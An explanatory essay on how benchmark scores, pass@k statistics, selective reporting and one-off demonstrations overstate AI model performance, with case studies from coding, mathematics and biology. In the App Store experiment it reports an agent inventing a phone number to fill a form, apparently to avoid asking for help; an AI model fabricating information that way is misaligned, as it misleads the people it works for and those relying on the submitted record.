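# Why benchmarks and anecdotes overstate AI model performance

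## What does a benchmark score or a demonstration measure?

Claims about what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do usually rest on either a benchmark or a demonstration. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. A demonstration is one example of a model's work, such as a program or a proof, that someone shows to others. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs that have learned to produce text and computer code by training on very large amounts of text.

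In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues review about 110 critical studies. They report that companies use benchmark scores to market new AI models, and that the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". They also cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark.

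Benchmark scores may not predict how a system performs outside the test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. According to the report, when tests misjudge usefulness, they mostly overstate it, because they leave out much of the complexity of real work. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks can overstate and understate a system's abilities at the same time. A system may do well on tasks that its developers could train it for, but fail others that are within its ability because a website's anti-robot check blocks it.

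A benchmark score can greatly understate a model's ability. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research. A researcher then found that the grading rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made their results impossible to reproduce exactly. After these faults were fixed and the setup was made less restrictive, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic has an interest in the higher score, but rejecting a correctly rounded number is still a grading error.

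### How a benchmark run works

A hypothetical online shop drops a customer's discount if the customer enters a discount code and then changes the number of items in the basket. To turn this fault into a benchmark task, someone saves a copy of the shop's code, describes the fault in writing, and adds tests, which are small programs that check whether the basket shows the right price. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has similar tasks based on real faults from popular software projects. A solution to one of these tasks passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without causing others to fail.

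A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called a harness (or, in some sources, a scaffold), sends it the task description and a list of tools it may use. The model replies with a command, for example to open the file that calculates prices. The harness runs the command and sends back the result. One attempt consists of repeating this exchange until the model signals that the work is finished or runs out of its budget of time or computing.

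A grader then scores the attempt. For the shop, the grader is a program that runs the tests; for a legal memo, it may be a human expert or a second language model with a list of criteria. The score can depend on whether the grader checks the result or the model's account of it. In Anthropic's example, a booking system ends by reporting that the flight is booked, but the attempt succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

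Models behave differently from one attempt to the next, so testers often run each task several times and average the results. With 100 tasks and 5 attempts at each, a model that passes 350 of the 500 attempts scores 70%. The model could always solve 70 of the tasks and never solve the other 30, or it could have a 70% chance of solving each task. A user who retries a failed task gains nothing in the first case but will usually succeed in the second.

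Chance affects the average too. If a model's true success rate is 70% and the benchmark makes one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the score will fall between about 61% and 79% in 19 out of 20 runs. A lead of three or four points over a rival may therefore be due to chance. The score also depends on the harness, the tasks and the grader, so changing any of these can change it even if the model stays the same.

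A demonstration has most of the same parts as a benchmark, but it has one task instead of a hundred, the presenter chooses that task, and there is no average. Anthropic had a group of Claude models write a C compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into machine instructions, at a cost of about $20,000. As Kapoor and colleagues observe, nobody can afford to repeat such an experiment hundreds of times. It shows that the models did this at least once under the conditions described, but not how often they would succeed. A single success could come from a model that succeeds nine times in ten, or from one that succeeds one time in fifty if the presenter was lucky or tried fifty times.

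### Four meanings of "the model can do it"

Suppose that several people now put the shop's fault to the same model, each of them a hundred times. (The numbers are invented, and prove nothing about the size of the gaps in real life.)

The benchmark's own testers measured a 70% pass rate when they wrote a clear description, let the model run commands, and allowed a generous computing budget. That score applies only to that test under those conditions.

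A reviewer tries the product as the vendor ships it. She uses the same description and tests, but the model spends less time reasoning before it answers and is not allowed to run the shop's code. Her score of 55 measures performance with default settings.

Next, a specialist team spends two weeks and $5,000 on getting better results from the model, which researchers call elicitation. The team rewrites the instructions, gives the model a browser to click through the checkout, and raises the computing budget. With these changes, the model scores 90%. Attainable performance is the best a model could do on a task with a stated amount of elicitation effort. For two weeks and $5,000, it is about 90%, or higher if the team missed something. The elicitation gap is the 20-point difference between the testers' result and the team's.

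If the team reached that 90% by adjusting its instructions through trial and error on this same fault, the wording it found may work only on that fault. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, therefore tells evaluators to tune on one set of tasks and report results on another. It lists failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

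Finally, the shop's own programmers use the product on a working day. They paste in a customer's complaint about an overcharge, but the customer forgot to mention changing the basket. The model's repairs pass the tests 45 times out of 100. The lead programmer reviews those 45 and rejects 10 because they would make the code harder to change later. The remaining 35% is delivered performance, which is what ordinary users get on their own work under ordinary conditions.

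Someone who says "the model can fix the bug" could mean any of the four figures. The figures don't always come in this order, because a programmer who knows the shop's code well and guides the model past its mistakes may get better results than the benchmark's testers did.

A buyer needs to know how well a model will perform in use. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, imagine a firm deciding whether to give a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports that staff finish their assignments 32% faster and that the assistant scores 89% on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The firm would buy the assistant based on those numbers. Mondal and Bhardwaj say it should first find out how the assistant affects senior, junior and security engineers separately, and whether people keep their skills over time.

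They support the argument with 28 cases in which systems tested well but were less useful in practice, including high-scoring code generators that introduced security flaws in nearly 40% of their solutions. The cases are good evidence that this gap occurs in several fields, but weak evidence of how common it is, because the collection consists of cases where something went wrong and a few of them (a hospital's sepsis alarm, a risk score for courts) do not involve generative AI.

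A safety evaluator wants to know what somebody could make the model do. If the task were to break into the shop, a 35% success rate among ordinary users would not be reassuring, since an attacker could also spend two weeks and $5,000. Kapoor and colleagues add that what a model now does only under favourable conditions may soon become widespread, and that policymakers need the time before then to prepare. NAAIMES likewise advises using mean accuracy to describe typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk.

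The evaluator also has a harder claim to prove than the buyer, who can run a trial on the firm's own work. Bengio and colleagues note that it is difficult to show with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous, because test results depend so heavily on the particular examples and prompts. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. For the shop's fault, the published 70% is too high an estimate for the buyer to use and too low for the safety evaluator.

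### Whether the test fits the ability

The task in the example may not be a fair sample of the ability people care about. A written exam on road signs measures knowledge of road signs, but even careful marking can't make it a useful test of driving, because a candidate can pass without ever having steered a car. As a driving test, it lacks what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users take it to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the idea to AI and points out that people want reliable estimates of capabilities, and that benchmarks matter only as a means to them.

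Multiple-choice scores can overstate how well a model understands a subject because, Bengio and colleagues write, the model can often reach the right option by a shortcut. In medicine, a model that always guesses will score better on such questions than one that sometimes declines to answer, but Kapoor and colleagues warn that guessing does harm when the model advises on patient care. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that gaps in construct validity like these are prevalent.

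NAAIMES separates this from external validity, which is whether test results carry over to the outside world. The shop's tests could accurately measure the ability to repair well-described faults and still be a bad guide to repairs that start from a vague complaint. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which researchers trained models further to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models.

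A score and delivered performance can part in five places:

- Choice of results: the vendor tries several settings, or collects many examples, and publishes the most favourable.
- Fit to the test: the developer trains the model on faults much like the shop's, or the answer itself has found its way into the training data.
- Grading: the tests accept a repair that the lead programmer would refuse, or refuse one that she would accept.
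- Setup: the tester's tools, instructions and budget are better than the user's, or worse.
- Kind of task: benchmark authors need tasks that they can describe exactly and grade by machine, and a good deal of paid work is not like that.

Testers still make most of these choices as they see fit. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the American standards institute NIST about its 2026 draft guidance, reports that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge.

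### Level and trend

Some questions depend only on the trend, which is how fast a measure of capability changes from model to model, and not on the level, which is how capable a model is at one moment. Suppose that the model after the one that scored 70% on the shop's fault scores 80% with the same harness and tests, and that both scores are 35 points above what the shop's programmers get. The first model's score is then twice what it should be, but the ten-point gain is correct. Software teams use scores this way when they track pass rates over time as a directional signal, which Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends. This works as long as the error stays the same. If the developer trained the newer model on faults like this one, the whole gain could be limited to the test.

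Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops in December 2025, report both a level and a trend. The most capable systems of that time succeeded half the time on software tasks lasting just over two hours, and the complexity of the tasks that such systems could complete was doubling about every seven months. The level depended heavily on the required success rate. At 80% instead of 50%, the tasks had to shrink to 25 minutes, which makes the same systems look about five times less capable.

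## How does picking the best of many attempts inflate a result?

A success rate also depends on how many attempts count towards it. The vendor in Mondal and Bhardwaj's example advertises an 89% pass@k score for its coding assistant, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If k is 1, the assistant succeeds on 89% of attempts, but if k is 10, an assistant that fails four attempts out of five can reach the same score.

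### At least one success

Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with chance p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent, so that one result does not affect the next. A single attempt fails with chance 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with chance (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% success rate has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and over a 99% chance in 100. Someone who makes 100 attempts and publishes only a successful one can make this model look as if it solves the task.

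The formula holds for a single task but gives wrong answers when applied to a benchmark's average success rate. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, on 164 short programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. If it had a 28.8% chance on every problem, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them. It solved fewer because some problems were far harder for it than others. On three example problems in the paper, its chances of success per attempt were 90%, 17% and 0.5%. At a 0.5% chance per attempt, 100 attempts produce at least one success only 39% of the time.

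To measure pass@k, a tester could simply make k attempts at each task and count the tasks with a success. Kulal and colleagues did this in 2019, but the results vary a lot by chance. Chen and colleagues introduced the estimator that became standard. The tester makes n attempts at each task, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success, averaged over the tasks:

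pass@k = average of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With ten attempts, one success and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five and 126 of them don't include the success, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed 10% success rate into the simpler formula gives 41%. The simpler formula is too low on average when the tester estimates p from a limited number of attempts, whereas the estimator is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero.

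### Who finds the successful attempt?

Pass@k counts a task as solved even if nobody could tell which of the k attempts was right. In another result from Chen and colleagues, a version of Codex with further training on correct functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. When it made 100 attempts per problem and the researchers used the benchmark's own tests to pick a working one, it solved 77.5%. When they instead picked the attempt the model had given the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. Without the tests, picking from 100 attempts gave only about 7 of the 40 percentage points of improvement.

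The best settings also depend on the number of attempts. A model's "temperature" setting controls how random its output is, and more randomness makes the attempts more varied, which helps if only one of them has to work. For a smaller Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. A developer who tunes a model for pass@100 may therefore publish a score from settings that would work badly for an ordinary user.

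Picking the best attempt is legitimate when the user has a good way to check the results. A programmer whose project has thorough tests can run a model that succeeds 5% of the time on 20 attempts and get a working repair about 64% of the time, though she pays for all 20. The same goes for an attacker, who can usually see whether a break-in worked. Pass@k with a large k may therefore be a better measure for a safety evaluator than the success rate of one attempt.

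When right answers are rare, a large share of the answers a checker accepts can be wrong, even if it rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. If a model is right 5% of the time, then out of 100 attempts the checker will accept about five right answers and five wrong ones. A user who makes up to 20 attempts and takes the first accepted answer will get a right answer about 45% of the time, a wrong one 42% of the time, and no answer 13% of the time.

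A person who reads 20 answers and publishes the best one is acting as the checker. An expert can check answers to her own questions this way, but someone who asked the model because he doesn't know the answer has no way to pick out the right one, so his chance of getting it is still 5%. Retrying also doesn't help when a wrong attempt does harm, for example when a shop's automated assistant refunds the wrong order.

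Models are often poor at checking their own attempts. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes a study of ten leading AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Making several attempts in parallel did not reliably improve the agents' results. The study attributed this to a "verification gap", meaning that the agents could not reliably identify which attempt had solved the task.

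Kapoor and colleagues suggest publishing the success rate per dollar, or pass@k with a large k, alongside the best result. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 5% of the time, each success costs $40 on average. That price may be low for a mathematical proof but far too high for booking a hotel.

### The best of ten equal variants

Selection can also inflate the score of a whole benchmark run. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a model's instructions on a benchmark of 500 tasks, and all ten have the same true success rate of 70%. With one attempt per task, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 2 points. One version might score 67% and another 71%. The developer keeps the version with the highest score, which is the luckiest one.

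Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true score, which is about 3 points here. The developer will typically publish 73% for a model whose true score is 70%, without cheating or making a mistake in any run. The excess grows with the number of versions, from about 1 point for the better of two to 5 points for the best of a hundred. It is also larger on smaller benchmarks. With 100 tasks instead of 500, the best of ten would score about 7 points too high.

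The calculation assumes that the errors in the ten versions' scores are independent. If all the versions run on the same tasks, an unusually easy set raises every score, and picking the highest adds less. If half of the variance in the errors is common to all ten versions, the excess from picking falls from 3 points to about 2. In practice some versions will also be better than others, so choosing the top scorer can be sensible, but its published score will still be too high on average.

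Testing the chosen version again on new tasks, and publishing only that second score, removes the inflation. This is why NAAIMES advises tuning on one set of tasks and reporting on another. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, describes such a procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff choose and adjust the harness on a small development set, then measure the model on a separate, larger set. If a company privately tests many variants of a model on a public leaderboard and publishes only the best score, without retesting that variant on new tasks, the winner's curse still inflates the published result.

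### Success every time

A customer-service system has to get the same request right for every customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, this chance is p^k. A model that succeeds on 90% of attempts has only about a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. To raise that chance to 90%, it would need to succeed on 98.7% of attempts.

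τ-bench simulates the customer service of a shop and an airline. A language model plays a customer with a request, and the agent under test has a rulebook and tools for looking up and changing orders or bookings. At the end, a program compares the company's database with the one correct outcome, and also checks that the agent gave the customer any information that the task required. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of early 2024, succeeded in about 61% of its attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and much worse than 61% on others. Researchers still use the measure. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training reliable tool-using agents, reports pass^k on τ-bench and on τ-trait, an extension in which the simulated customers have different personalities.

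An average score doesn't distinguish a model that always solves the same half of the tasks from one that has a 50% chance on every task. After eight attempts at each task, the first model has still solved only that half. The second has solved nearly every task at least once, but almost none of them all eight times.

GPT-5's results on METR's tasks lie between these extremes. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR estimates that GPT-5 has a 50% chance of succeeding at tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest. The last row of this table uses an assumed 50% chance of success for each of the "sometimes" tasks.

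| Model | Average score | At least one success in 8 | 8 successes in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks, never the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| One third always, one third never, one third half the time | 50% | 66.5% | 33.5% |

METR normally runs each task six times, and a model with a 90% chance of solving a task will pass all six runs 53% of the time. GPT-5 would probably have failed at least once on some of the tasks it solved in every run if METR had repeated them more often.

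A firm that can check answers reliably should prefer the erratic model, because a few retries will solve almost any task. A firm that wants to leave the work unattended should prefer the dependable model, provided it can find out which half of the tasks that model can reliably solve.

Very high reliability is also hard to measure. METR publishes the task lengths at which models succeed 50% and 80% of the time but not the length for 99%, because measuring that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

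### Are newer models more consistent?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues report the most thorough test of repeated runs in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, handling files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

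Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, which removes most of the deliberate randomness, although results can still vary because of how computers carry out the calculations. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose, changed the data format, and asked the agents how confident they were in their work. They used the results to calculate twelve measures of reliability.

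Outcome consistency is the measure closest to pass^k. If a model solves a task in a fraction p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and the researchers average this over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all of them succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed.

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task and do not use the same one each time.

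The first version of the paper understated the models' consistency. Its formula scored every task with mixed results as zero, so four successes out of five counted no better than three. The project's results page, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, uses the corrected formula and lists outcome consistency between 0.55 and 0.87 for the 15 agents.

The old scores have one use, since they equal the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, an older results page for that model, reports 67.7% accuracy on the 26 airline tasks and an outcome consistency of 0.538, so the five runs agreed on 14 tasks. On the other 12, some runs gave the customer the right result and others didn't.

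The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds only 16.7% of the time but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, because it fails at most tasks every time. The four most accurate agents, which succeed 75% to 80% of the time, score between 0.81 and 0.87, while ten of the other eleven score between 0.55 and 0.73. These scores fit poorly with the paper's statement that consistency has improved little. Part of the difference arises because an agent that succeeds at nearly everything has little room to vary, but customers still benefit from the consistency.

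The results on confidence help explain the verification gap. On τ-bench, most models' confidence in their work was no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to tell them apart. An agent choosing among its own attempts at a τ-bench airline task would therefore often do no better than picking one at random. Most models were somewhat better at separating successes from failures on GAIA.

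Two benchmarks, with one harness for each, are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general. The zero temperature may also have made the models look more consistent than they are in normal use. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect low reliability to hold back the use of agents, but they add two reasons why they could be wrong. First, accuracy might become so high that it no longer matters whether the few failures are predictable. They reply that unattended, high-stakes work would need an accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course for that. Second, reliability may be improving fast even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy, because a straight line through their early results reaches perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect progress to follow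 that line, because they think going from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

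## What can a demonstration or a user's report prove?

A single success refutes the claim that AI systems cannot do a given task. *About FrontierMath* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls recent AI contributions to research mathematics an "existence proof" in this sense.

One success is much weaker evidence of how often a system succeeds than of whether it can, especially if the presenter may have made other attempts off camera. Even if the presenter names the task in advance and the model succeeds on its only attempt, a viewer has reason to doubt only success rates below 5%. The true rate could still be 10% or 20%. The success alone also doesn't show what it cost or how much of the work people did.

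### A video and ten "unsolved" problems

In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini models with a video in which a person draws, moves objects around and makes hand signs while a computer voice comments without delay. When the person silently shows a fist, a flat hand and two fingers, the voice identifies the game as rock paper scissors. Google said in the video's description that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, but did not mention there that the model had neither watched the video nor heard anyone speak. Google later confirmed that its staff had given the model still pictures from the footage and typed prompts. For the hand signs, they had shown it all three pictures together and hinted that it was a game.

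The model could name a game from three photographs and a hint, but viewers thought they were watching it follow live video and speech, which is a different and harder ability. Google and OpenAI both offered assistants with that ability about a year later.

A claim can also fail because nobody checked what the success consisted of. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website to catalogue the problems posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996), also a mathematician. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the catalogue holds 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved at the time of writing. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems.

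Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation. He had marked a problem as open if he did not personally know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he didn't know about. Weil deleted the post. Finding a forgotten paper is useful to mathematicians, but the post had presented the results of a literature search as new proofs. The following year, an OpenAI model did resolve an Erdős problem that no one had solved, the unit distance conjecture.

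Even when an AI system does solve an open problem, the problem may have been easy. Epoch AI points out that many Erdős problems had received little attention and turned out to be easy once somebody made a modest effort. Its *FrontierMath*, which introduces a different set of unsolved problems, asks how hard people had previously tried to find the early AI solutions.

### A compiler and a browser

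The C compiler that Claude models wrote in two weeks for about $20,000 is a better-documented case. Kapoor and colleagues, who surveyed ten such projects, report that it passed 99% of a demanding set of compiler tests and could compile the Linux kernel, the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom. At about the same time, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had hundreds of agents write a web browser of about a million lines of code in a week. The browser could display real websites, and Kapoor and colleagues estimate that it cost between $10,000 and $50,000.

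Both programs exist and do much of what their makers said, but both have faults. Programs built with the compiler run slower than those built with GCC, the standard free compiler, even when GCC's optimisations are switched off. Once the compiler reached about 100,000 lines, the agents' fixes began to break working features. The first entry on the project's public list of faults is titled "Hello world does not compile", referring to the one-line program that beginners write. Someone who tried to build Cursor's browser reported 32 errors.

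People judged the compiler differently depending on what they compared it with. Enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering done in days, which no earlier agent could have managed, while critics compared it with what a competent compiler engineer would write. Kapoor and colleagues consider the two projects strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on well-specified tasks, but weaker evidence that the results meet production standards.

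It is also hard to tell from the finished program how independently the agents worked. According to the survey, people only set up the browser project. But when the agents worked as equals, only two or three did effective work, and the rest became useful only after the project adopted a hierarchy. A firm that wanted to repeat the result would need that hierarchy too, and knowing the price of the computing wouldn't help the firm set it up.

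### The enzyme announcement

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* claimed that Claude had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases and picked out 20 for closer study. Reverse transcriptases copy RNA into DNA, and biologists use them in many laboratory methods.

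One agent noticed a row of repeated DNA segments in viruses that infect bacteria. The segments were next to the gene for such an enzyme and the gene for an unknown protein. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic called the new system ART.

Several limits were public from the start. Nobody knew what ART does, no outside scientists had reviewed the paper, and people had carried out all the laboratory experiments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* adds that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, so the claim to novelty covered only the wider system, including the repeats and the unknown protein. Although the system's function was unknown, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council on the same day that the finding, which he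 called preliminary, "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism".

A few days later a group at the University of Copenhagen disputed the account. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched its work. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of the same New York Times story, gives more detail. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, said he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the related RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. The group had used the same data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic said its agents had found on their own. Mestre had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript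 about the enzymes to Claude, and worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not learned from users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them.

Mestre's account makes the biology more credible, because a second group says it saw the same thing. It also makes the finding less novel, because ART was apparently already known, though unpublished. Whether Claude found it independently is still in dispute. In Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues base their claim on records of the agents' sessions, in which Claude reads the DNA directly and remarks on the unusual repeats. The team also found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

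The session records are good evidence that the model could spot the repeats, but weaker evidence that nothing had prepared it to look there. A model that had learned from a draft thesis that these enzymes were interesting might leave a very similar record. An outside auditor could test Mestre's suspicion far more directly by searching the training data for his drafts.

### Counting the failures as well

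In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write that AI solutions to open problems "fall short of a systematic study of AI capabilities", so they built a benchmark to provide one. Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems from his catalogue, looking for those that seemed most difficult and interesting. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can consult a stored collection of mathematics papers.

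Epoch ran five models. GPT-6 Astra, in a version from before its release, solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different setups, and reported them separately from the official score. Over all these attempts Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
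| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| All the others | 0 of 172 | |

If Epoch had published only the five proofs, readers could not have known that Astra solves problem 74 every time and problem 571 perhaps one time in three. They also would not have known about the 172 failures.

The cost would also have been misleading. The cheapest successful attempts at the five problems, one for each, cost about $1,600 in total, but Epoch spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, nearly 140 times as much. A similar gap is possible in a claim OpenAI made in August 2026, when it announced that an internal version of Astra had produced new results on ten open problems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying that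 the tokens (the units of text that models process) "needed to find solutions" would cost roughly $2,000. The quoted wording doesn't make clear whether that figure includes failed attempts. If it doesn't, OpenAI's full bill may have been many times larger.

The official score of 3% may also underestimate Astra's mathematical ability. Writing a proof in Lean can be far more work than finding it. The proof of the unit distance result takes 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, while a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines. The budget also affected the score, since every success on problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300.

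Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by October 29, 2026. Many came from OpenAI, which released over 700 proofs that month. Epoch lists outside solutions but does not count them towards any model's score. The 3% figure describes one model's single attempt at each problem with a fixed budget, while the 17 solutions, a quarter of the set, include everything anyone had achieved with any amount of effort. The 3% is more useful to a mathematician deciding whether to spend $300 on a similar problem, while the solutions are better evidence of whether AI can solve such problems at all.

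### An app in the App Store

A single demonstration can also be informative if the people who run it keep a full record. In an experiment called CRUX #1, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the paperwork around it, such as security certificates, a privacy policy, screenshots and Apple's questionnaires. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called OpenClaw, had its own virtual Mac, an email account, and accounts for storing code and dealing with Apple.

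The researchers rehearsed twice without submitting anything. In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, complete the forms and submit it. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People had to step in five times. By the researchers' count, four of these interventions had nothing to do with the agent's ability. A person had to click through certain security dialogs because Apple does not let software do it, approve the release, and restart OpenClaw after it crashed. The fifth was due to the agent's own failure to find the Apple account login details it had received earlier. It asked for help, and after a team member suggested reusing the details, it found a stored access key and carried on.

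The researchers admit that counting the crash as an infrastructure fault was a judgement call. That choice is reasonable if the aim is to measure what the model can do. But for a user who wants to leave the agent alone for ten days, a crash that needs a restart is a failure whichever component caused it.

The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The agent spent the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. The researchers had set it to check every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual thirty, which made the bill much larger. Partway through, without any instruction, the agent handed the checks to subagents and shortened its notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. The setup had also taken eight hours of people's time and $50 of computing.

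The app worked, but its sound switch did nothing, and one of its App Store screenshots had visible formatting errors. Apple approved it anyway. The records also show that the agent made up a phone number to fill in a form. The researchers had told the agent they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they suspect this may have encouraged it to invent the number instead of asking.

With all this information, a reader can decide whether "an AI agent published an app" is a fair description. The experiment still doesn't establish a success rate. Because Apple's reviewers raised no objections, it also doesn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection.

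### Do users know how much AI helps them?

Even people who use a model every day have to guess how much time it saves them. A programmer who fixes a fault with an AI tool doesn't also fix it without one, so she doesn't know how long that would have taken. Daily users' reports might still seem more reliable than a company's demonstration, because these users have seen the model succeed many times on their own work.

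In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested such guesses for METR. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were large and popular, averaging about 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each of the 246 tasks. Because they defined the tasks before the toss, AI could not make them look more productive by leading them to split their work into smaller pieces.

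When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they recorded the time each task took, including changes that reviewers asked for. The researchers measured the effect of AI as

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

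adjusted for the predicted difficulty of the tasks. A result of −50% would mean that AI halved the time.

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. Before the study, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning 38%.

A single task shows the size of the error. If a programmer spent 71 minutes on a task with AI and believed AI had cut the time by 20%, she thought it would have taken 89 minutes without AI. The trial's estimate implies that it would have taken 60 minutes.

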